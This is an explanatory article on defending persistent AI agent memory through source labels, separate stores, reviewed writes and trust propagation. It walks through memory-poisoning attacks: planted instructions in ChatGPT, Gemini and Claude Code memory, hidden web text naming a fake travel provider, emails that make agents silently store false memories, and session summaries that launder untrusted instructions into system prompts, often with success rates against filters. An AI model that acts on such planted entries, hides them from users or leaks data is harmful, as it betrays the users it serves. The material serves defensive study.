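# Design controls for persistent agent memory: source separation, reviewed writes, protected policy settings and secret blocking

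## How agent memory works and why it needs controls

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line. The model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Its only information about a particular user or job is in the context window, the text that the surrounding software supplies at that moment. Persistent memory makes up for this by storing information in one session that the agent can use in later ones. A memory entry is a single stored item, such as a fact, a preference, a record of past work, a procedure or a rule.

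Memory makes an agent more useful, but also easier to mislead, because the agent draws its entries from whatever it handles while working, including strangers' web pages and emails. Designers can build controls into the memory itself. They can separate what the user wrote from what the agent read elsewhere, require review of writes that would change later behaviour, prevent the agent's memory tools from changing its rules and permissions, and block passwords and keys from being stored.

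### What an agent remembers, and in what form

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides long-term memory into three types. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the environment, such as preferences, policies and subject knowledge. Experience memory records the agent's past actions and their results, so that it can repeat successes and avoid failures. Procedural memory holds reusable sequences of steps that the agent loads and follows when a matching task comes up. Dash and colleagues consider procedural memory the higher-impact target for an attacker because it directly governs what the agent does, while the other two types only inform its reasoning.

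This division is based on content and is a poor guide to how much harm an error could cause. A preference for aisle seats and an employer's limit on travel spending both count as factual memory, but a mistake about the limit could cost far more.

Memory also takes different physical forms. HERMES, an agent from the developer Nous Research, copies its memory into the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) as a frozen snapshot when a session starts. OpenClaw, the other agent that Dash and colleagues studied, reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool. This kind of search often relies on a vector store, which converts each entry into a list of numbers so that entries with similar meanings lie close together, then retrieves those nearest to the query. Consumer assistants commonly keep a list of saved user facts. According to Microsoft's *That helpful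 “Summarize with AI” button?*, a report from February 2026, assistants now remember preferences, details of past projects and explicit custom rules, and Microsoft 365 Copilot shows users its memory as saved facts. Procedures tend to be stored as files, which HERMES calls "skills".

Dash and colleagues define a memory system as a tuple M = (S, W, R). S is the persistent store, W is the write function, which turns the current context into an update of the store, and R is the retrieval function, which takes a query and returns a subset of the entries. In a system that loads everything at the start of a session, R filters out almost nothing, so a bad entry reaches the model every time. In a system that searches, the same entry has no effect until a query retrieves it.

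### From arrival to action

Suppose an AI office assistant books travel and answers mail for one employee. While planning a trip, the employee types that she prefers aisle seats. Her message enters the context window, which also contains the system prompt, the web pages the assistant has opened and the results of its tool calls. The model selects the preference to keep and calls a memory tool, and the software stores a note that the user prefers aisle seats. The context is lost when the session ends. Three weeks later, she asks for a flight to Lisbon. The software either loads the note with the rest of the memory or retrieves it through a search for travel preferences, and the assistant books an aisle seat without asking.

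The stored line doesn't have to record who supplied it. Dash and colleagues observe that current systems have no robust way of tracking where entries came from, and that typically nothing checks what the model decides to write before it is stored. When the agent later retrieves the line, it treats the contents as trusted knowledge, which does no harm when the line is about a seat.

Dash and colleagues distinguish four write channels, or routes by which content enters memory, based on what triggers the write and what determines its content.

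| Write channel | What triggers the write | What decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A direct request to remember something | The instruction itself, which the agent stores without further reasoning |
| Standing write policy | Any incoming content, which the agent weighs against a general rule in its system prompt | The model's judgement of what satisfies the rule |
| Compaction | A system event, such as a full context window or the end of a session | The summarising prompt together with the model's own summary |
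| Experience to procedure | Something in the agent's own work: a new workflow, a recovery from an error, a user's correction, a success | The model's judgement that the work makes a reusable procedure |

Compaction replaces a long working history with a summary, which the software may then save to memory. The input does not determine which channel a memory write belongs to. If an employee asks the assistant to turn a finished job into a skill, the write counts as explicit instruction because her request triggers it and determines its content.

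Each channel has its own weakness. A model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens with no structural boundary between them, so a request to remember something can work from a web page much as it would from the user. Standing policies are often vague. The version of OpenClaw that Dash and colleagues examined had a rule like "save what is relevant or important", and a false statement can easily look relevant. Compaction prompts usually don't require the model to distinguish trusted sources from untrusted ones. An outsider can even influence when compaction happens, because the text an agent reads counts towards the limit that triggers it.

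The procedure channel is newer, and OpenClaw lacks it. HERMES writes a skill file without any check of its content, then revises the skill as it gains experience with it. The revision process treats every step that ran without an error as sound, so a harmful step that causes no error becomes more firmly established each time it runs, and later steps may come to depend on it.

### What persistence adds to prompt injection

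Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads material and wrongly follows text in it as an instruction. For instance, a hidden line in a web page might get an assistant to forward a private email. Some definitions are broader, and the one in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) also includes a legitimate user's own input if it changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The effect of an injection ordinarily ends with the session, so an attacker who wants to repeat it has to get the model to read the text again.

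Memory poisoning, which means causing an agent to store content that misleads it in later sessions, removes that limit. One successful write is enough. According to Dash and colleagues, the attacker needs the agent to write to memory, the entry to contain what the attacker chose, and a later session to retrieve it. The attacker they describe can only leave text where the agent will read it, and has no direct access to the memory or system prompt and no way to pose as the user.

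That text need not look like an instruction. In one of their examples, a document on network administration says it is standard procedure to re-enter login details at a certain outside address, and the agent stores this as network policy. The document contains no command for a filter to catch, and in their tests, existing prompt-injection detectors only partly covered attacks of this kind.

The effect of a poisoned memory can also be delayed. *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, published in Homeland Security News Wire, compares memory to an assistant's notebook, into which somebody slips a line saying that a certain person's requests are already approved. The assistant works normally until such a request arrives and it consults the notebook. The article discusses 2,614 simulated attack runs against agents with memory, which its writer examined with Hadis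 Karimipour of the University of Calgary. Attacks that shifted behaviour gradually, or that waited for a trigger, could get past evaluations that looked only at individual steps. The runs are evidence about how hard poisoning is to notice, but because they were simulated, they don't show how often anyone attempts it.

### The ChatGPT demonstration of 2024 and its successors

In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, that outsiders could write to ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had only recently added the feature, which was on by default. It placed saved facts at the end of the system prompt, so each new chat began with them. Rehberger got ChatGPT to save false memories using a connected Google document and an uploaded image. A web page failed at first, then worked some of the time. He could create dozens of false entries at once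 or delete all the real ones, and the main sign of either was a small "Memory updated" notice above the reply. OpenAI closed his report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability.

Rehberger followed this up in September with a more serious version. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how he combined the memory problem with an older flaw in the ChatGPT app for macOS, which leaked data to an outside server when the app displayed an image. A single visit to a hostile website planted an instruction in memory. Every new chat then loaded that instruction, and the app kept sending the user's messages and ChatGPT's answers to the attacker. OpenAI fixed the leak that month but left the write path unchanged, and Rehberger said a website or document could still store arbitrary memories.

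Researchers have since found other ways to plant instructions in an assistant's memory. Tenable's advisory *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes a flaw that the security firm began trying to report in December 2024. By then, ChatGPT handed web browsing to a second model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories. But SearchGPT's output went back to ChatGPT, and instructions in that output could still reach the memory. Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini’s long-term memory* reports that Rehberger got lasting entries into the memory of Google's assistant, despite safeguards meant to stop Gemini from using sensitive tools while it processed untrusted material. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* covers an attack in which Radware, another security firm, planted persistent instructions in ChatGPT's memory.

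The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation whose lists of software risks many security teams work from. On 9 December 2025 it published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which includes "Memory & Context Poisoning" as ASI06 (OWASP, 2025). The list's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), described the risk in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* as behaviour that changes long after the initial interaction, and gave the Gemini attack as their example. They put hidden prompts under a different entry, goal hijacking (ASI01), so OWASP treats poisoned memory as a risk in its own right. The two risks still overlap in OWASP's separate list for language models used as components of other software. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the August 2026 edition of that list widened its entry on prompt injection to include memory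 persistence.

A case from Cisco shows why the ASI06 entry covers more than chat assistants. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), the entry's co-lead describes MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco's researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer copied a code repository, let the agent help, and approved the installation of some missing packages, all routine steps in software work. Hostile content from the project then reached the agent's global configuration and persistent memory. Through the memory it entered the system prompt, where it could influence other projects and survive a restart. Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. Unlike OpenAI's repair of the macOS app, this changed how much influence a stored entry could have.

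### Who is doing this outside the laboratory

Researchers produced every case above. The best evidence of memory manipulation in ordinary use comes from Microsoft, whose security team examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. The team found 50 distinct prompts designed to plant a promotional entry in an assistant's memory. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. The prompts were usually embedded in a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking the button opened the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked it to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

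These were attempts, and Microsoft did not measure how many succeeded. It notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours previously reported in its own Copilot no longer worked when it tried them. Ready-made tools for building such buttons are freely available. The report is good evidence that companies want a place in assistants' memories and can easily try to get one, but weak evidence about how many memories now hold such entries. The method is awkward to defend against because the text arrives in the user's own input box, as if she had typed it.

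There is less documented evidence of criminals using memory poisoning. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, told IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers are not yet using it broadly and that most demonstrations come from security researchers. He expects attackers to adopt it because it lets them quietly keep a foothold without a malicious program running. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports a related case. The firm Forever Security says it found a hostile AGENTS.md file, a type of instruction file that coding agents read and obey, in the downloads folder of a customer's machine. The file told the agent to install malware and hand over session tokens, and the firm says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage. This is not memory poisoning in the strict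 sense, because the agent had not saved the file itself, but a file that an agent loads and trusts affects its behaviour in much the same way as a memory entry.

Incident counts are of limited help in judging this risk. OWASP collected 7,714 recorded incidents involving language models for its August 2026 list. According to Invicti, prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten on those numbers alone, but practitioners voted it first. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if few people were attacking. Poisoned memory is probably even harder to count, because weeks can pass between the write and the harm.

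### Five candidate entries

The case for controls does not rest on attackers alone, as the office assistant shows. Over a few weeks of work, five things come up that it might save:

- The employee writes in the chat that she prefers an aisle seat.
- A web page, which the assistant opened while comparing hotels, claims that a certain firm is her company's official travel provider.
- The summary of a long session includes the statement that the user agreed to skip two-factor login, the second proof of identity (often a code sent to a phone) that an account asks for after the password.
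- Her employer sets a limit on what the assistant may spend on a trip.
- She pastes an API key into the chat while asking for help with a script. The key is a string of characters that lets whoever holds it use an online service in her company's name.

Once in memory, each of these is a line of text much like the others, and a model that reads them back has little basis for deciding which to believe or obey. Memory is meant to hold entries like the aisle seat, and a good control would let them through. The travel provider entry closely resembles those that Microsoft found companies trying to plant. It might be true, but the web page isn't sufficient evidence for it.

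It is harder to tell where the line about two-factor login came from. The employee may have agreed to skip the check, or a web page may have said she had. Dash and colleagues give an example in which a page tells the agent to remember that the user prefers to skip this check. The agent stores this as the user's preference, and all later sessions leave the check out. After compaction, both histories can produce the same sentence.

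The spending limit is genuine, and the employer had the authority to set it, but it is at risk if it is stored in memory that the assistant can rewrite. Anyone who poisons that memory can then raise the limit, and a careless summary can raise it by accident.

The API key is also genuine, and it is a problem even without an attacker. In *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory* (Help Net Security, 2026), Chris Latimer, chief executive of the agent-memory company Vectorize, describes reading through the memory of the coding agents he was using. He says developers give these agents API keys, credentials and sensitive documents, and the agents save much of that to long-term memory, where it sits in plain text on workstations and in cloud services. Latimer gives no count, and he has a commercial interest in the subject because he sells memory software. Still, any agent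 with a standing policy to save useful information could do the same, because a working key is useful information.

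## Separating what the user wrote from what the agent read

An untrusted source is one that an outsider can influence, such as a web page, incoming mail, a shared document or the output of a tool. Trusted sources are the ones outsiders can't write to. For the office assistant, these are mostly what its user types and the settings her employer controls. Source separation keeps entries from the two groups apart so that the software can treat them differently.

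Trust in this sense concerns who can put text into a channel. People often confuse it with the truth of the content and with its authority, meaning what the entry may influence. A hotel's website is an untrusted source, but the check-in time it lists is probably correct. The employee is a trusted source, but she may misremember when her passport expires. If she types that her travel budget has doubled, the software can identify her as the writer, but the budget should stay where it is because her employer sets it. Software can often establish who produced a piece of text, but it can check the truth of only a few kinds of statement, and the designers have to decide on authority themselves.

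### Why the software has to record the source

A model receives everything as one stream of text and can't reliably distinguish which parts came from whom. A plausible false fact also looks no different from a true one. The surrounding software therefore has to record the source of each piece of text when it arrives, while that information is still available.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that special tags divide a model's input stream into roles such as system, user and tool output, and that developers intend models to give each role a different rank. If models respected the tags, a separate record of where each piece of text came from would be less necessary.

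Ye and colleagues tested whether models use role tags to identify the source of a passage. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical web text wrapped in different role tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% on average with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, so the result depended on writing style rather than tags. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion of style with role was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

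In the same paper, however, all but one of the tested models obeyed an ordinary command hidden in a web page in at most 2% of runs. The attack's success rate rose to between 56% and 70% once the page also contained text imitating the model's reasoning, so Ye and colleagues think the models had memorised familiar attacks.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) included saved memory notes in its tests of 14 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). It gave each model conflicting instructions, such as two naming styles for the same field, and varied only how each instruction arrived. When the user's instruction and a memory note shared one message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed one of the two followed whichever came first. When they were in separate messages, only 23% to 63% did.

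Labels did not make models rank instructions dependably either. Laddha and colleagues also told models to obey instructions according to numbered priority tags, and no model reliably kept even two tiers apart in 95% of usable replies. The conflicting instructions were harmless and the study did not include the leading closed models, so the figures don't translate into attack rates. They suggest that adding "source: web page" to a memory entry, and leaving the model to act on that label, is a weak control. Models can often tell where text came from, but not dependably enough to decide permissions.

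*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) gives a good example of the third step. An email falsely states that a colleague's address has changed, the agent stores the new address, and a later message to the colleague goes to the attacker. A true notice would look the same. A filter can catch some false entries because they contain invisible characters or phrases like "from now on", so the premise applies only to false entries that come from careful attackers or honest mistakes.

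An agent has to record the source of content on arrival because later processing can destroy the evidence. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) describes how summaries made at compaction lose the source of untrusted content. A system could ignore a fact's source, though, if it had something to check the fact against. GitHub's coding agents check facts against source code. The office assistant can't check a colleague's new address in a similar way unless it can consult a company directory.

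### MemGhost: incoming mail as a source

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest test of email as a route into memory, in a July preprint titled *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. Their system, MemGhost, generates one email for each false memory an attacker wants to plant. The attacker can't see the victim's assistant, doesn't know which model it runs, and gets only one attempt.

The researchers placed each email among harmless ones on a real mail server, and an agent read the inbox either on a schedule or because the user had asked. In a later session, with the email no longer in context, the user made an ordinary request. An attack counted as a complete success only if the agent had stored the false memory, its visible reply had not revealed this, and its later behaviour followed the memory. Zhang and colleagues used 52 cases for training and tested on another 56, with these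 rates of complete success:

| Model | Scheduled mail check | Mail check at the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |

MiniMax's 21.4% understates how often the model stored the false memory. It did so in 98.2% of those cases, but it tended to write out its reasoning where the user could see it. An email that simply asked the agent to save something without telling the user never worked on GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, which fits the finding that models recognise crude attempts. The type of storage made little difference. With GPT-5.4 and scheduled checks, the attack succeeded 85.7% of the time on both OpenClaw and HERMES after Mem0, a vector-based memory product, replaced their memory files.

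Defences that inspect content or behaviour did poorly. DataSentinel, which screens incoming text, missed 91.59% of the emails. AgentDoG, which audits the full record of what an agent did, missed 93.46% on OpenClaw and 40.38% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside material, still stored the false memory in 49.07% of cases.

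Zhang and colleagues also imagined a vigilant user who asks the agent to list what it checked and did. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, complete success dropped from 75.0% to 1.8%. But the agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have had to read the reply and remove the entry.

The headline rates should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers kept only the 108 of 200 candidate cases in which the false memory changed GPT-5.4's behaviour when inserted directly. An arbitrary false memory would change its behaviour less often. They also assumed that the email had already reached the inbox, and did not model spam filters.

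The paper recommends provenance tagging, another name for source labels, but gives no measured result for it. Its conclusion lists content tagging among the defences that reduce injection, but the evaluation covers only the tools above and the vigilant user. The preprint is unfinished, with a placeholder in its limitations section. MemGhost still gives a strong reason to try labels, because every hostile message reached the agent through the mail tool. Software could therefore have marked them all as incoming mail, however convincing the wording was.

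### What a source label contains

A workable label has five fields. The table fills them in for the claim about the official travel provider.

| Field | What the software records | Travel-provider entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source class | The route by which the text arrived | Web page |
| Author | A verified identity, a claimed one, or "unknown" | Unknown |
| Session | The session and the user it served | The employee's hotel search |
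| Time | When the text arrived and when the agent stored it | Date and time of each |
| Link to the original | An address and, ideally, a saved copy | The page's address and its text that day |

The saved copy matters because the page may change or disappear before anyone checks it. The author field is the least reliable part of the label. Zhang and colleagues point out that the mailbox interfaces agents use supply the sender's name as it appears in the message, without the technical records of how the message travelled. Even a message that passes every standard authentication check may come from a compromised account or from a domain the attacker legitimately owns. The label should therefore show whether the software verified the author or only copied the name.

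The software must fill in these fields itself. If the memory tool let the model supply the source, a hostile page could get the model to write "user". When the model has read several things before writing an entry, the software may not know which of them the model drew on. The cautious choice is then to give the entry the least trusted class present in the context.

Flynn's memory guard is a small working example. Its documentation, *guard* (2026), describes a package in the Go programming language that attaches one of six prefixes to an entry's source:

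| Prefix | Origin of the content | Trust level |
|---|---|---|
| `user:` | The operator's own instruction | Trusted |
| `agent:` | The agent's own notes and lessons | Semi-trusted |
| `tool:` | The output of a tool call | Untrusted |
| `inbound:` | A received message | Untrusted |
| `web:` | Content fetched from the network | Untrusted |
| `external:` | Any other outside origin | Untrusted |

A function works out the trust level from the prefix whenever the software needs it, so there is no separate trust field to fall out of date. Before storing an untrusted entry, the guard scans it for hidden characters and obvious injection phrases, and refuses the write if it finds any. According to the documentation, rewording or translation can defeat the phrase scan, and the main protection comes from the source classes. The guard doesn't refuse trusted or semi-trusted entries on these grounds, since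 a legitimate note about an attack may quote the attack.

The guard's weak point is that it counts entries with a missing or unknown prefix as semi-trusted. If a developer forgets to tag a fetched page, the guard treats its text as the agent's own work and does not apply the refusal. The documentation calls this default fail-safe because such entries never become fully trusted. Treating them as untrusted would be safer, though the guard would then wrongly refuse some notes.

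The guard also returns entries on recall as before, so the host program has to look up the trust level and act on it. According to its documentation page, the module's latest version no longer includes the package. The page lists no other package that imports it. Flynn's guard is a useful example of a label scheme, but it provides no evidence of how one performs in use.

### Labels, separate stores and excluded sessions

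The most precise way to separate sources is to label each entry. The assistant can then keep a user's preference and a hotel's opening hours from the same session and treat them differently. This depends on labelling every write correctly and on software checking the label whenever the source matters.

A system can separate what the user wrote from what the agent read by keeping them in different stores. *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends dividing memory by session, user, tenant (a customer organisation), agent or group. AWS's memory service does this with namespaces, which work like folder paths containing the user's identifier. A permission policy outside the agent limits which namespaces the agent can reach and denies the request if the agent constructs the wrong path. AWS accepts shared namespaces,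 such as a product knowledge base for all support agents, provided someone has designed and authorised the sharing.

Separating memory by user stops one person's poisoned memory from reaching another's. It doesn't separate an employee's own words from a web page her assistant read, because both are stored in her memory. Separating those requires one namespace for what she stated and another for what the assistant read. The software, rather than the model, would have to choose the namespace for each entry. Entries from both namespaces are mixed again when they return to the context window, so the software also needs to preserve the distinction there.

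AWS also recommends signing each sensitive record with a cryptographic code when the agent writes it and checking the code when the agent reads it. A mismatch shows that somebody altered the record in storage. The check can't detect an entry that was false when the agent wrote it, because the software would have signed the false version. AWS's statement that such checks catch poisoning attempts is therefore true only of tampering with stored records. They would not catch the MemGhost attack, because its emails never touched the store directly.

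Excluding whole sessions avoids having to trace individual sentences to their source. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes memories in the background after a thread (a conversation) has been idle for some time. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, setting `disable_on_external_context` to true keeps a thread out of memory generation if it used outside context, such as web search, tool search or calls through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to external tools. A single search excludes everything in the thread.

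That protection is off by default; OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* lists the setting as `false`. Memory is also off by default, but a user who turns it on and changes nothing else can get memories from threads that searched the web.

Even when enabled, the exclusion can discard what the user wrote. If the employee mentioned her aisle seat preference while the assistant was searching for hotels, the assistant would lose that preference too. The exclusion also has a gap, because the documentation's examples of outside context are all tools. They don't include text the user pastes, or files in a copied code repository, which was the route into Claude Code's memory in Cisco's MemoryTrap case.

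### Write permission and checked citations: GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot, a set of coding agents, restricts what may enter shared memory partly by who started the work. GitHub's documentation, which describes the feature as a public preview, distinguishes facts about a repository from a user's preferences. Copilot creates repository facts only in response to actions by users with write access to that repository and memory enabled. Other users with memory enabled can benefit from those facts, but only while working on the same repository. A user's preferences apply only to that user, but they apply across repositories.

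According to a GitHub engineering post about the design, an agent creates a memory by calling a storage tool when it discovers something likely to matter in future tasks. The entry has a subject, the fact, citations to specific lines of code, and a reason for keeping it. In GitHub's example, Copilot reviews a proposed change that updates a version number in three files. It stores the fact that the three must match and cites the relevant line in each. If a less experienced developer later changes only one, Copilot can point out the other two.

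At the start of a session, the software adds the repository's most recent memories to the prompt. Before relying on a memory, the agent compares the cited lines with the stored fact. If the code contradicts the memory, or the cited lines don't exist, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version. If the cited lines support the memory and it is useful, the agent can store it again with a new timestamp.

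This check tests whether the fact is true now, which can't be determined from who wrote it. It suits code because the agent can confirm or refute many claims with a few quick reads. According to the engineering post, the agent "is prompted" to perform the check, so it depends at least partly on a model following an instruction. User preferences get a looser check. Their citations may include the user's own words, and Copilot uses its "best judgment" to confirm that a preference still applies, according to the documentation.

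Expiry limits how long a bad entry can last. When GitHub announced the preview, it said memories would last 28 days. The current documentation specifies that Copilot deletes an entry after 28 days without use, and that the timer may restart whenever Copilot validates and uses the entry. A false memory that keeps passing validation could therefore last much longer.

GitHub tested the design by planting false memories in repositories. These memories contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent locations. According to GitHub, agents checked the citations, found the contradictions and corrected the entries "across all test cases". The post doesn't give the number of cases or a failure rate, so we can't tell how much confidence the result deserves. The test also favoured the design, because each false memory contained the kind of error the check is designed to catch. A harder test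 would use a misleading claim whose citation leads to a comment or document that supports it.

GitHub also measured how useful the memory was. In code review tests on noisy memory pools, precision rose by 3% and recall by 4%. In live comparisons, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes with memory and 83% without it, while positive feedback on review comments rose from 75% to 77%. These figures show that restricted, checked memory can still help developers, but they don't measure resistance to attack.

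Requiring write permission offers limited protection because it applies to the person who starts the task, who may not have written the text Copilot reads. For example, a maintainer with write access might ask Copilot to review a stranger's proposed change. According to the documentation, Copilot can capture facts from changes that the owners later reject, and the citation check is meant to stop those facts from affecting later work. The check should work on the main branch, which doesn't contain the stranger's code, but the same citation could pass on a branch that does.

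### When the sender and the author differ

All these methods are easiest to apply when the person who sends the text also wrote it. If the employee pastes a web page into the chat and asks for a summary, a simple scheme would mark the page as her own words. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tests a similar case. A user gives the agent an outside document with a harmless question, and the agent may store a rule hidden in the document as the user's own requirement. When the user later asks for a calendar event, the agent adds the attacker's account as an attendee.

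The "Summarize with AI" buttons raise the same problem. Microsoft (2026) illustrates the possible harm with a fictional finance chief who clicks one on a blog post. Weeks later, the assistant strongly recommends the company that planted a prompt in the button, and his firm commits millions to a contract with that company.

For pasted or prefilled text, the interface can identify whether the words came from an attachment, a link or the keyboard, which is information the model lacks. Codex's terminal interface already detects bursts of pasted text by default, although OpenAI's configuration file doesn't connect this to memory. The software could label this text "supplied by the user, author unknown" and keep it separate from the typed request. The employee may have pasted her own notes, but she can say so, and asking her does less harm than attributing a stranger's rule to her.

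"Remember what that page said" is harder because the employee gave the instruction but the page provided the content. Dash and colleagues would class it as an explicit instruction. The assistant should save something like "On 3 October, this page listed the hotel's checkout time as 11:00", and label the entry with the page as the source and the employee as the person who requested it. Her request authorises the assistant to keep the claim, but she hasn't vouched for its truth or given the page any authority over bookings.

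Suppose a colleague writes in a shared channel that the Lisbon meeting has moved to Thursday. Flynn's guard would treat the message as untrusted, like any other inbound text. *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan's post for the security company Forcepoint, puts Slack and Teams messages in a middle category, between a company wiki and an unknown web page. Both choices are defensible, because the workplace system has probably verified the colleague's account, but she may be quoting a stranger or somebody may have taken over the account. If the message is labeled with her account name, the assistant can use it to suggest a new flight date. The assistant shouldn't save the message as the employee's own preference or treat it as permission to buy a new ticket.

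The agent's own conclusions need a record of their inputs. If the employee books an aisle seat three times, the assistant might reasonably infer a preference. If the assistant reads a persuasive page about a hotel chain and concludes that the employee likes the chain, its evidence came from the page. Both notes would fall into Flynn's semi-trusted class and be treated alike. A stricter rule gives each inference the trust level of its least trusted input and links it to all its inputs. The seat note then has the same trust level as the employee's own choices, and the hotel note is still treated as web content even though the assistant wrote it.

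### The travel-provider entry

Faizan's post describes a nearly identical case. An attacker publishes a travel advisory that looks legitimate and hides text near the bottom naming "ABC Travel Support" as the official emergency booking provider. A person viewing the page in a browser wouldn't see the hidden text, but the program that prepares the page for the model extracts everything, so the model receives hidden and visible lines in the same form. The assistant stores the claim and recommends the fake provider a month later, when the user's flight is cancelled.

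Faizan describes the accompanying code as a concept rather than a full attack. It is a short simulation that uses fixed text patterns, not a language model, to decide what the agent remembers and retrieves. It makes the sequence easy to follow but can't show how often a real assistant would be fooled.

His proposed record for the entry includes the website, the source type and whether the user has confirmed the claim. It also includes a trust score and a risk score, which a gateway uses to decide whether to store the entry. The record keeps the original evidence available, which is useful because a single score can hide why a claim scored badly. A page may score badly because its author is unknown or because it contradicts something the company has already said, and these problems need different checks.

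The label partly determines how the office assistant should handle the line. The web page is an untrusted source with an unknown author. Because the employer chooses the company's travel provider, the assistant should not store the page's claim as a fact about the company. If it keeps the line at all, it should put it in the store for outside content, as a record of what a certain page claimed on a certain day, and the entry should not influence bookings or payments.

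When the employee next needs to change a flight, the assistant can look up the provider in her employer's travel policy or ask her. If the employer uses that firm, the assistant can save a new entry that cites the policy. The old entry should keep its web label, because confirmation from another source doesn't change where the first claim came from. The employee typed the aisle seat preference herself and the choice is hers to make, so the assistant can store it under her name and use it for the next booking without this check.

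## Keeping the source label through summaries and checking it before an action

Software can record where a web page came from when the page arrives, but an agent rarely stores the page itself. It stores a sentence or two in its own words, and that new text may have the wrong source label or none at all. Label loss occurs when an untrusted source label disappears as an agent summarises or rewrites content. Papers on the subject usually call this laundering.

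The line about two-factor login can enter the office assistant's memory through a summary. The employee asks for help with a hotel booking portal, and the assistant opens a help page, which the software correctly labels as web content. The page includes the claim that the user has agreed to skip two-factor login. When the session runs long, the software has the model summarize it, and the summary includes the claim alongside several true statements about the trip. Because the model wrote the summary, the software stores it with the agent as its source. In the next session, the line looks like something the assistant learned from its user.

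Label loss can happen without visible harm. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured label loss and unauthorised actions separately on scenarios from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents that use banking, messaging and travel tools. When the small open model Qwen2.5-3B wrote the memories, 99% of the malicious cases produced an entry that presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or a confirmation. The agent took the unauthorised action in only 8.3% of them, so a test that counts only successful attacks would make this memory look fairly safe.

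### A session summary as the route into memory

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, demonstrated the loss of source labels on Amazon Bedrock Agents. The team built a travel chatbot that could book and cancel trips and read websites. At the end of each session, a model summarised the conversation using Amazon's standard prompt, which asks for the user's goals and the assistant's actions. The model's input included the text of any page the chatbot had fetched, so an outsider could write part of that input.

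The hostile page contained instructions for the summariser rather than the chatbot, so the conversation looked normal to the user. The summariser included these instructions in its summary under an invented topic, and the service saved the whole summary. When the user returned days later to book another trip, the software placed the summary among the system instructions. This put text from the least trusted source in the session into the most influential part of the prompt. The chatbot made the booking and also sent its details to an outside server.

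Unit 42 gave each user a separate memory, which confined the damage to one person. The team also left Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's content filter, off. Amazon replied that the filter's prompt-attack policy effectively protects against this attack, and Unit 42 agrees that the service's built-in protections can stop it. Unit 42 describes the problem as prompt injection in general rather than a vulnerability in Bedrock. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it succeeds.

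### The low-water-mark rule

Kenneth Biba proposed a computer security model for handling information from mixed sources in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Earlier models protected secrecy by keeping secret information from people without clearance. Biba's model protects integrity by assigning integrity levels to programs and data, and preventing less reliable information from contaminating more reliable information.

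In its strict form, the model forbids a program to read anything below its own level, which would stop an assistant from browsing the web. The low-water-mark form allows the program to read, but lowers its level to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* explains the principle by saying that low-level information "pollutes" whoever reads it. For agent memory, this means that a derived entry takes the lowest trust level among its inputs:

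trust(entry) = min(trust(input 1), trust(input 2), …, trust(input n))

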